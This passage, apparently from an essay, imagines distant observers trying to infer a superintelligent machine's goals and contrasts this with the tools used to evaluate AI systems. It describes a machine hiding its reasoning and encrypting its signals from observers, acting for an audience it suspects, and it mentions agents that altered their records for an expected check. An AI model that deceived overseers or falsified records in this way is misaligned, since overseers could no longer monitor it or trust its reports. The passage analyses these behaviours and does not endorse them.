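Observers who keep a safe distance from the planet would lack nearly all of this. They would have no activations to probe, and even if they captured one of the machine's computers, they would have no examples with known goals to help them interpret its activations. They couldn't ask the machine to continue a text, restart it and ask again, or compare it with 55 others. They would also have no record of its reasoning. Even if they had one, a machine that knew they could read it would have the same reason to disguise its reasoning that it has to disguise its actions.

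Observers might intercept signals between the machine and its probes. METR learned a great deal from the agents' messages, but its investigators often found them hard to interpret without context, even though they were in a kind of abbreviated English. A superintelligence could encrypt its signals so well that observers would learn only their timing, number and destinations.

Distance does give the observers one advantage. If they are 200 light years away and announce themselves by radio, their message takes 200 years to arrive, and the light showing the machine's response takes another 200 to come back. For 400 years after sending the message, they see a machine that has not yet heard from them, and they can compare that with what it does afterwards. If it suddenly stops adding to the heap and starts planting forests, they should give more weight to the heap as evidence of its goal. But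 if nothing changes, the machine may have been acting all along for an audience it only suspected, as the agents did when they altered their records for a check that nobody was going to make.
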